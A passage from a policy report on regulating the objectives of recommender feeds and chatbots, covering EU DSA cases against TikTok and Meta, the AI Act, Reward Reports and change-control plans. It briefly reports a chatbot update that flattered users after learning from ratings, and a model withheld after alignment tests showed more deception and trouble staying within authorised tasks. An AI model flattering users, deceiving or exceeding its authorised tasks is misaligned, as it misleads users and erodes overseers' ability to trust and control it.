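An inspector can test a chatbot's memory in a similar way, by mentioning an invented pet in one conversation and asking about it in the next. Training is much harder to check from outside, because one conversation among millions rarely leaves a detectable trace in the finished model. A regulator would need the company's records of which conversations it used to train each model, and the company would have to have kept those records honestly.

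A ban that covered only watch history would leave a platform free to use location, time of day or type of phone instead. California's law closes most of these gaps by covering any information associated with the user or device. This breadth makes the law easier to enforce, but it also rules out using survey answers that could improve a feed.

### Deleting models built on unlawful data

If a company has trained a model on data it had no right to use, deleting the data doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore ordered companies to delete the models too. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly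 Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had allegedly collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

Both companies settled, so no court had to decide the limits of the remedy. The European Data Protection Board also said in a 2024 opinion that authorities may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

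Deletion can deter companies more than a modest fine, because it takes away what they gained from the breach. But the size of the loss varies greatly. A company that already retrains its feed on a few weeks of data could replace the model fairly quickly. The developer of a general assistant might lose a very expensive model over conversations that made up a tiny part of its training data, and a court could well find that disproportionate. Users would also lose the model and any companions built on it.

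An order also has to cover models that the data shaped indirectly. A company might train a reward model on unlawfully obtained chats, use its scores to train a chatbot and then delete only the reward model. The chatbot would keep the behaviour those scores rewarded. Even if the company deletes both, it can collect new ratings with consent and train another chatbot for the same objective. If most of the people who agree to give ratings like flattery, the new chatbot will also learn to flatter them.

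## Duties to assess and reduce the risks of recommender systems

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to look for harm that their own systems may cause and to reduce it. Unlike a limit on data, this requirement makes companies consider whether their objectives are harmful, though it does not set an objective for them. This approach is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. In 2026 the European Commission began using the requirement to challenge how TikTok, Facebook and Instagram choose what people see.

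### The DSA's procedure, from assessment to appeal

The duties now apply to 28 services above the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, the company examines how its design and algorithms could cause harm |
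| Mitigation (Article 35) | The company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing its recommender system |
| Audit (Article 37) | An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks every year whether it has met its duties |
| Investigation | The Commission opens a case and gathers evidence |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission sets out its accusations, and the company can read the file and reply |
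| Commitments | The company may offer changes, which the Commission can make binding instead of ruling on the breach |
| Decision and fine | The Commission can find a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Appeal | The company can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision or change the fine |

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers risks from both a service's design and how people use it. These include risks to minors, physical and mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights. The Commission only has to prove that a company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, not that its feed changed what anyone wanted. This avoids most of the problem of setting a baseline for people's preferences, which makes the AI Act's ban on manipulation hard to apply. But the duty doesn't cover a change in preferences that harms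 none of the listed interests.

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the Commission can still drop. After a final decision, the company would draw up an action plan and the Commission would judge whether the plan was good enough, but the Commission could not rewrite the feed on its own. If the company then failed to comply, it could face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

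### What the Commission wants TikTok and Meta to change

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system could harm its users. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission asked TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks and disable infinite scroll "over time", but said only that it should adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

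The findings against Meta on 10 July concerned similar features of Facebook and Instagram but dealt more directly with what the systems are optimised for. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) alleges that Meta disregarded information about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", without specifying how much less. Meta can reply in writing before the Commission decides. A separate investigation into "rabbit holes" on both platforms continues.

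A rabbit hole is a run of similar recommendations that keeps narrowing what a user sees. On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor effectively reduced the risk of rabbit holes in its For You feed. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission asked TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026).

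All three sets of findings were still preliminary in early December 2026. But in nine months the Commission had moved from asking for changes to a recommender to naming a feedback signal it wanted removed. This came close to prescribing methods, a choice the law leaves to companies.

The Commission objects to viewing time because it says TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. In an invented example, a feed scores each video by the seconds it expects the user to watch, minus a penalty weight times the predicted chance that they will press "not interested". A weight-loss video has 30 expected seconds and a 30% chance of "not interested", while a cooking video has 12 seconds and a 2% chance. With a penalty weight of 40, the weight-loss video scores 18 and the cooking video scores 11.2. The button lowers the weight-loss video's score, but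 the user still gets that video unless the weight is above about 64.

In this example, removing viewing time would put the cooking video first. In a real feed, likes and repeat views could take the place of viewing time. The request to rely more on explicit preferences therefore matters at least as much, but its effect would depend on how much weight those preferences get. The effect of a similar rule in the proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from using engagement signals alone to choose what children see, would also depend on that weight. Commission officials said that the TikTok investigation had inspired this rule, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

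### How strong the case against TikTok is

Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" option stopped working after a while. They said they hadn't needed access to the exact algorithm.

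The officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge the evidence. Amnesty International has published tests of its own. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes research in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Tests like these reveal what the feed can show an account that engages with such videos, but not how many real teenagers this happens to or how much worse it makes them feel.

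Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Commission's Meta findings contestable and treats their value as largely strategic and symbolic. The companies could argue that Article 35 requires effective measures but leaves the choice of measures to them. On that view, the Commission could reject TikTok's safeguards as ineffective but could not insist that it stop using viewing time. The Commission presents the design changes as examples, which is consistent with this view. If the findings become decisions, the EU courts will probably have to settle how much the Commission can require.

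Spreading out similar videos could also harm some users. A teenager who watches many videos about sadness may be looking for people who feel the same way, and the change could make those people harder to find. The Commission is not asking TikTok to remove the videos, so users could still search for them. But the risk is a reason to test how a new ranking affects well-being, as well as how often it shows similar videos.

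### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Article 34 sets no numerical limit on risk. In its 2025 assessment, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm people even when every video is within the rules, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the assessment gives little information on how TikTok measured the risk, including how often similar videos follow the first one, whether they become more extreme, and whether such runs keep people watching longer.

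TikTok gives one set of ratings to its whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates severity as "Medium-High", probability as "Likely", and the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium". Such a broad rating can hide a badly affected minority. If 98% of users get 3% of their videos on one distressing theme and the other 2% get 60%, the average is only about 4%. A regulator would need to see the distribution, or at least the figure for the worst-affected users.

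TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", or avoiding runs of similar videos on such themes. It does not publish how many similar videos it allows, and says it adjusts this limit to the latest information. To support the "Medium" rating, it cites removals of videos that break its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these figures don't measure whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok has no reason to remove. A platform could double its removals and still show a user five weight-loss videos in a row.

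The Commission has not published a limit either. It says that TikTok's measures do not "sufficiently" reduce how often similar content appears, which implies a threshold, but a company couldn't tell from the press release whether two such videos in ten would be acceptable. Dittmer wants the EU to set binding design standards and make companies prove that they meet them. That would give companies clearer targets and relieve the Commission of much of the burden of proof. But the EU would have to base its choice of standard on evidence that is still thin, and companies could easily meet a limit on consecutive similar videos, for example, by putting an unrelated video between each pair.

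The published assessments cover objectives even less than repetition, and Albert and colleagues found that they largely avoid discussing engagement-based ranking. TikTok's assessment discusses its recommender at length but does not explain how the risk would change if the recommender maximised something else. Article 34 does not clearly require that comparison. The Commission could issue guidance asking companies to run the feed with and without viewing time in its objective, and to report night use, repetition and users' own ratings for each version.

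According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, cited by Martin, TikTok tested changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects and withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The report doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. Companies need comparison groups to measure whether a safeguard works, but the DSA leaves it to the company, in the first instance, to decide when the early results are good enough to give the safeguard to everybody.

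### How long cases take and what they cost

The DSA has produced binding results, but none yet on what a major feed optimises. The table shows the number of months to each binding result or, where there is none, to early December 2026.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Binding result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 | 3 |
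| TikTok's advertising transparency | February 2024 | May 2025 | Commitments, December 2025 | 21 |
| X's blue ticks, advertising records and data access | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 23 |
| TikTok's addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | None yet | 33 |
| TikTok's rabbit holes | February 2024 | November 2026 | None yet | 33 |
| Meta's addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | None yet | 30 |

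TikTok Lite was a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards as an urgent measure, and TikTok withdrew them within days and later made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU. The case was unusually easy because the rewards were new and separate from the feed, and the missing assessment was a breach that could be established without psychological evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) reports that TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, and the For You feed they use can't be withdrawn in the same way.

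The delay matters because feeds change much faster than cases proceed. A platform that retrained its feed daily would do so about 1,000 times in 33 months. TikTok could reply to the November findings with evidence about a system that has changed since investigators tested it. An appeal could add years to the case.

Delay can also save a company money. If changing its feed would cost a company 2% of its worldwide turnover each year, delaying the change for 33 months would save 5.5% of a year's turnover, almost as much as the maximum fine of 6%. Stokel-Walker describes TikTok's fine as based on the turnover of its parent, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be about $11 billion. But the Commission rarely has reason to impose the maximum, and its fine on X was tiny by comparison.

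Complying with the procedure is cheap for companies of this size. They pay for their own assessments and audits, and contribute to the cost of supervision through an annual fee capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. For Meta, whose net income was about $62 billion in 2024, the cap would be roughly $31 million. A company that makes a loss pays no fee, however many users it has. Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled them because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct this.

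The larger burdens are the revenue a platform might lose with a less engaging feed and the expertise regulators need. Commission officials told Martin they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. Much of that work should apply to other platforms, so later cases may be quicker. Officials say they are already looking beyond TikTok.

### Children's feeds in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments, but its regulator, Ofcom, has set out in more detail what platforms should do about children's feeds, in codes that have applied since July 2025. If a feed poses a medium or high risk, the platform should keep out posts that are likely to be pornographic or to encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It should give less prominence to other harmful material, such as violent posts, dangerous stunts and posts that promote hopelessness or shame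 people for their bodies. Large services should also let children say that they don't want more of something, and use that feedback to rank posts.

A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the corresponding duties. It may use other methods if it can show that they work. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Companies have a much clearer idea of what is enough to comply with the codes than with the DSA. An inspector can set up a test account for a 14-year-old and check whether posts about self-harm appear. But most of the rules on feeds concern kinds of content, so a platform can filter out what is banned, demote what is harmful but allowed, and rank everything else to maximise viewing time. A long run of "what I eat in a day" videos might break no rule in the codes if none of them encouraged an eating disorder or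 shamed anyone. The Commission chose videos of roughly this kind for its case against TikTok.

The Act requires services to consider features that affect how much children use the service, and gives autoplay as an example. A platform's risk assessment can therefore include heavy use, but Ofcom's measures for feeds do not require the platform to change the objective that encourages it.

### Similar duties for chatbots

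The EU AI Act creates a comparable duty for general chatbots by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Every signatory to its safety chapter must assess four risks: "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

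The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Signatories test their models, decide whether the risk is acceptable, add safeguards if it isn't, and report to the Commission's AI Office. As under the DSA, companies propose the acceptable level of risk themselves. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

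This definition fits election propaganda better than sycophancy. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered a very large population, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to distort what users believed, and it is doubtful that a habit learned from thumbs-up ratings is "strategic". A developer could also test whether its model can persuade people of a false political claim in ten minutes without ever testing whether a month of conversation makes them prefer the model to their friends. The code asks signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four, so the AI Office could press for tests of emotional dependence, but it would have to argue that such dependence is serious and widespread enough to count as systemic.

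The DSA may offer another route. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must meet the duties to assess and reduce risks by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" under Article 34, which would require OpenAI to assess it too. The assessment could cover how OpenAI's reward signals and its use of return visits to choose between versions affect users' mental well-being.

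Companion apps could escape the risk duties in both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Most have far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users at which the first law's duties apply. When an app is built on another company's model, the AI Act's systemic-risk duties generally stay with that model's developer, who may never see how the companion behaves after a month with a lonely user. The app company does see this, but neither law requires it to look for harm.

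## Records of objectives and review of updates

A company can't properly judge the risks of an objective unless someone has written it down. The EU and China require companies to record parts of it, and some companies publish parts voluntarily. But feeds and chatbots keep changing after launch, so a record goes out of date unless the company updates it. An approval may also apply to a version that is no longer in use.

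### What companies must write down, and who can read it

| Record | What it must contain about the objective | Who can read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parameters (DSA, Article 27) | The most significant criteria for choosing what users see, and the reasons for their relative importance | Everyone, in the terms and conditions | Since February 2024, and earlier for the largest platforms |
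| Documentation of high-risk systems (AI Act, Annex IV) | What the system is "designed to optimise for", and relevant changes over its lifetime | Regulators, and any outside body that certifies the system | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (AI Act, Annex XI) | What the model is "designed to optimise for", as applicable | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Since August 2025; older models by August 2027 |
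| Algorithm filing (China) | The algorithm's type, uses and purpose, with a self-assessment | The regulator; the public sees a summary | Since March 2022 |

Article 27 is the only EU duty in the table that requires companies to inform users directly, and they can meet it without revealing much. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that platforms need not describe every parameter and that the duty does not apply to search engines. It may therefore not cover OpenAI's ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a search engine.

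The feed described earlier scores posts on likes, comments and whether users would find them "worth my time". Its terms and conditions could list these three criteria and explain that comments matter most because they show active interest. That description would be accurate whether the "worth my time" criterion had a weight of 1 or 2, but the user would see post B first in one case and post A first in the other. The DSA also requires companies to notify users of significant changes to their terms and conditions, which gives companies a reason to word them so loosely that they can change a weight without changing the text.

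The European Commission's *Annex IV* is more demanding, because it also requires companies to explain the relevance of the system's parameters and why their performance metrics are appropriate. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and ordinary feeds are not on the list of those systems. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* that Green lawmakers unsuccessfully proposed adding the recommender systems of very large platforms. Some feeds might still qualify, because the list includes certain systems that affect access to self-employment, and many creators earn their living from what a feed shows. An AI companion that infers users' emotions from their voices would probably count as high-risk too, but one that reads only text would not, because the relevant entry covers only emotion recognition from biometric data.

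Annex XI covers the models behind most chatbots. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must maintain the documentation the annex requires and give it to the AI Office on request. A developer could truthfully write that it trained the model to predict the next word and then to write answers people prefer. That description fits nearly every chatbot and doesn't show whether, or how much, users' thumbs-up ratings counted. Developers of models with systemic risk must add more about fine-tuning and alignment, where applicable. But a company that uses return visits only to choose between finished versions could argue that return visits are not part of what the model is designed to optimise for.

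In China, recommendation services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the regulator within ten working days of launch, and update the filing within ten working days if the details change. The self-assessment goes to the regulator, while the public summary covers the algorithm's basic principle, mechanism, uses and purpose. A purpose such as "helping users find videos they like" would fit almost any feed, including one that aims to make users dependent, which China bans.

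### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) divides a machine-learning task into data, a model and an optimisation problem. Developers already had standard documents for the first two, called datasheets and model cards. The paper proposed one for the optimisation problem, and Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a detailed template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows the template's six sections filled in for an imagined video feed.

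| Section | What it asks | Entry for the imagined feed |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when was this reward in use? | The feed team; this formula since 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | What is the goal? Which metrics are in the reward, which guide tuning, and which does the company only monitor? What has gone wrong before? | Goal: videos people are glad they watched. Reward: likes × 1, comments × 15, "worth my time" × 2. Tuning: daily users. Monitored: teenagers' use after midnight. Known failure: comments reward arguments |
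| Institutional interface | Whom does the system affect, and how can they understand or contest its decisions? | Viewers, parents, creators and advertisers; viewers can press "not interested", but creators cannot appeal |
| Implementation | How does the company build and measure the reward? What data does it use, and how often does it retrain? | Nightly retraining on three weeks of data; 1% of users answer surveys, and heavy users supply most clicks |
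| Evaluation | How does the company test the system, and what standards must it meet? | Two-week live tests; teenagers' night use must stay within 2% of its March level |
| System maintenance | When will the company review the report, what triggers an earlier review, and what has changed? | Quarterly review, or at once if night use exceeds the limit; a changelog |

Suppose night use rises by 3% in June and triggers a review. The team finds that automatic tuning has cut the "worth my time" weight from 2 to 0.9, because lower weights brought in more daily users. At 0.9, the feed again ranks post B above the post users would find more worthwhile. The team restores the weight, excludes it from automatic tuning and records the reason in the changelog.

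Gilbert and colleagues ask for reports to cover the metrics used to tune a system as well as those in its reward. Without that requirement, the imagined report would include the survey term but omit the daily-use metric that was undermining it. They consider the changelog the main difference between these reports and other documentation, because each entry revises the assumptions in earlier reports. They also suggest that a company could give a defined group, such as users, the power to demand an audit.

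Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot designed to improve through feedback from users, which Meta launched in August 2022. Working with its designers, they compiled a report with questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the company to take it offline and who could veto its operation. Designers who volunteer may answer such questions candidly, but a company that expected an investigation might not.

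A report based only on a company's own metrics would also miss any harm the company doesn't measure. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) suggests drawing on users' comments and crowd-sourced data as well. Parents, for example, might notice that a feed was keeping their children awake before the company started measuring late-night use.

### What X and OpenAI publish voluntarily

X publishes its ranking code and working weights, which is much more than Article 27 requires. The code still doesn't show what the neural network has learned, or which metrics led X's managers to choose those weights.

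OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. This may well produce better chatbots, but outsiders now have fewer exact rules to test them against.

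The Model Spec does not include the weights of OpenAI's reward signals, the data behind its reward models or the usage figures that influence which model version the company launches. It also can't guarantee that models will behave as it describes. The Model Spec in force in April 2025 already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but OpenAI still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

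### Why approval at launch is not enough

Imagine a regulator that approves a feed and lets the platform update it as long as no new version raises night use by more than 1% over the previous one. The platform updates weekly, and each update raises night use by 0.9%. Every version passes, but after a year:

night use compared with launch = 1.009^52 ≈ 1.59

Teenagers are using the feed 59% more at night than when the regulator approved it.

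If the regulator compared each version with the approved one instead, the second update would already fail, because night use would be 1.8% above its level at launch. School holidays also affect night use, so the platform would have to keep the approved version running for a comparison group.

Freezing the system would not completely solve the problem, because a chatbot whose parameters never change can still alter how people search, write or look for advice. Gilbert and colleagues call the changes a system causes in the world around it "exogenous feedback". Tests before launch can only involve people whose habits the system has not yet changed.

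### Agreeing changes in advance, as with medical devices

US regulators faced a similar problem with medical software that learns. A manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

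FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. Take software that looks for strokes on brain scans:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from newer scanners.
2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update. The plan might require every version to detect at least 90% of strokes in each age group.
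3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

If a new version detects only 88% of strokes, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The guidance also covers automatic updates and versions that adapt to a particular hospital, which roughly correspond to online learning and personalisation.

A plan for the imagined video feed might look like this:

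| Change | What the plan would require |
|---|---|
| Nightly retraining on the same signals | No new review if teenagers' night use stays within 2% of the approved version |
| Moving a weight by up to 20% from its approved value | A live test first, with the result in the changelog |
| Adding a signal, such as how long users hesitate before scrolling | A new review |
| Tuning for a different metric | A new review |

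The comparison with medicine has limits. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a stroke, but no comparable test shows whether a user's new taste is good for them. Regulators would first have to agree on measures such as night use or regret. Manufacturers also need approval to sell many medical devices, whereas platforms don't need a licence to launch a feed. A legislature would have to create an approval requirement before it could exempt planned changes from it, and US platforms would probably challenge that requirement under the First Amendment.

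### Planned changes and feedback loops in the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before launch and again after any "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented don't count as substantial.

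For most listed uses, though, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no regulator has to agree to the plan beforehand, as the FDA must in its scheme. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. If a plan allowed every weight to vary between 0 and 100, the provider could argue that any change to the formula was planned. It would still have to stay within the limits of its risk assessment, which it would also have written.

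One of CERRE's examples is close to a change of objective in a feed. A retailer uses AI to rank job applicants and adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings. The risks may change even though the code and training data have not, and CERRE wants guidance on whether this is a substantial modification. It suggests criteria, a typology of technical changes and lists of examples that would and would not qualify. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules on updates, were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, but it is still unclear which updates count as substantial modifications.

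A plan can also fail when systems are connected. Suppose a planned update makes a hospital's risk-scoring software more accurate. A second system that uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, a planned change to a feed's ranking could affect which notifications a separate system sends at night.

The Act also deals with feedback loops directly. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence future inputs. A feed creates this kind of loop when it learns from users' reactions to what it has shown them. But the word "biased" may limit the duty, because a feed that strengthened everyone's taste for outrage equally might not be biased in the sense of treating groups differently.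 Most feeds also fall outside the high-risk rules.

General-purpose models have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. Researchers at the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, discuss measuring how much a modified model's capabilities or individual answers differ from the original's, to help decide whether the modified model is legally a new one. An average difference could hide the changes that matter most here. If an update completely changed a chatbot's replies to the 2% of users who were vulnerable and didn't change its replies to anyone else, only about 2% of answers would differ.

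### Reassessment in China

China's Measures on companion chatbots require a new safety assessment when new technology significantly changes the service. A company that doubled the reward for long conversations could argue that it had used no new technology. Reaching a user threshold also triggers an assessment, but a growing app passes each threshold only once.

Provincial regulators also review the assessment reports in writing every year, according to Latham & Watkins. If a company has not carried out an assessment, the regulators can order one and inspect the company's premises. An annual review lets regulators ask about the objective, but a company that updated its chatbot weekly would release about 52 versions between reviews.

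### Keeping up with live tests

Large platforms test many changes at once on different groups of users. A platform that ran 500 two-week tests at a time would run 13,000 a year. If each test took a reviewer two working days, reviewing this one platform's tests would require about 120 full-time staff.

The statistical problems would remain even with more staff. If all 13,000 changes were harmless and the check for night use gave a false alarm 5% of the time, reviewers would have to investigate 650 harmless changes. Changes can also interact, and 500 simultaneous tests contain 124,750 pairs. Each part of the GPT-4o update, for example, had looked beneficial by itself.

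Regulators can't realistically review every test, but they could let companies log routine changes and reserve advance review for new signals, new tuning metrics and new groups of users. A long-running comparison group would show the combined effect of the routine changes. Companies might split a large change into small ones to avoid review, so limits on unreviewed changes would have to apply to the total change since the last approval.

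The law on the tests themselves is unsettled. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE warns that treating every external test as real-world testing could impose heavy burdens, while a very permissive reading could undermine the Act. An experimental feed affects the people in a test group in the same way as a finished one.

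### Companies' own release gates

Companies can move faster than regulators because they see test results first. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

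The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that an internal review can stop a commercially important launch. By contrast, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. But Astra's reported failures concerned deception and authorisation, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model for making users dependent. OpenAI also chooses the tests and pass marks, and can change both.

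A law could leave those choices to companies but require them to write down the pass marks before testing, keep the results and record who approved any exception. This would cost little, since companies already run the tests. It would also make it harder for them to lower a pass mark after seeing that a popular model had missed it.

### Costs, trade secrets and empty paperwork

Documentation is cheap for large companies. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk AI. A platform that had to spend the lower amount on every daily retraining would pay €8.7 million a year. A small companion app could not afford that. Meta could, although waiting for each review would probably cost it more.

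The EU has tried to reduce the burden on smaller firms. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them use a simplified documentation form and postpones the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. Companies still lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

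Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing a record than against keeping one. If a detailed formula were published, competitors could copy it and creators could write posts to suit it. Soon after X released its weights, people were publishing articles on how much a copied link was worth. Moehring and colleagues propose letting regulators read the exact weights in confidence while the public sees approximate ones. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the DSA's transparency rules will matter only as much as oversight bodies use them.

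Even a confidential record should be specific enough for a reader to predict which of two posts the feed will choose, or what kind of reply a chatbot's training rewards. "We optimise for relevance and satisfaction" is too vague for that, even if it is true. Regulators could require numbers, the metrics behind launch decisions and a reason for each significant change, though they would still need a way to check whether the answers were true.

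Companies also have a reason to record as little as possible. An engineer who notes that a new weight raised teenagers' night-time use by 3% creates evidence that a regulator or a court may later use against the company. Lawmakers could counter this by making a missing entry a breach, whatever effect the change had on users.

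## Checking a company's objective from outside

A company can keep a complete record of one objective and use a different one. To detect this, an inspector needs evidence that the company did not write for inspectors. The kind of evidence available depends on how much access the inspector has to the company.

### With no access to the company

An auditor can write a program to run pairs of test accounts like those described earlier. Such tests can show that a feed responds to viewing time, but that is weak evidence of its objective, because a feed built to predict satisfaction might also learn from viewing time.

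Auditing a platform from outside is laborious. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok profiles minors and shows them advertising, covered four topics in one location for ten days. Even so, the researchers needed expensive machines to analyse videos in real time, and they had to monitor the accounts continuously and keep TikTok from banning them. Each account was new and had a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several interests and a long history.

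Some auditors now use language models to simulate users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) takes its personas from survey data and compares versions of the same persona that differ in one attribute. The model's quirks should cancel out in this comparison if they are the same in both versions.

Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the results had changed significantly. Small differences in the test accounts' topics or behaviour also altered the results. Data obtained under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) suggested that TikTok's recommender may sometimes have disregarded the accounts' explicit actions. An auditor could easily conclude that a feed ignores all likes when it ignores only those from accounts that look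 automated.

Browser extensions avoid this problem by recording what volunteers see. They can also re-rank posts, as in the experiment by Stray and colleagues. But they don't cover phone apps, and volunteers may not be typical users. An auditor also can't give a real person a different history to see what the feed would have shown them.

Users can also donate their data. People in the UK and EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) used this right to study Uber's pay and pricing without the company's permission. A similar file from a video app might list years of viewing, but it probably wouldn't include the candidate videos that the feed didn't show. An auditor could therefore see someone's viewing become more extreme without knowing whether the feed had caused the change or responded to it.

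### With the company's data, or control of a live test

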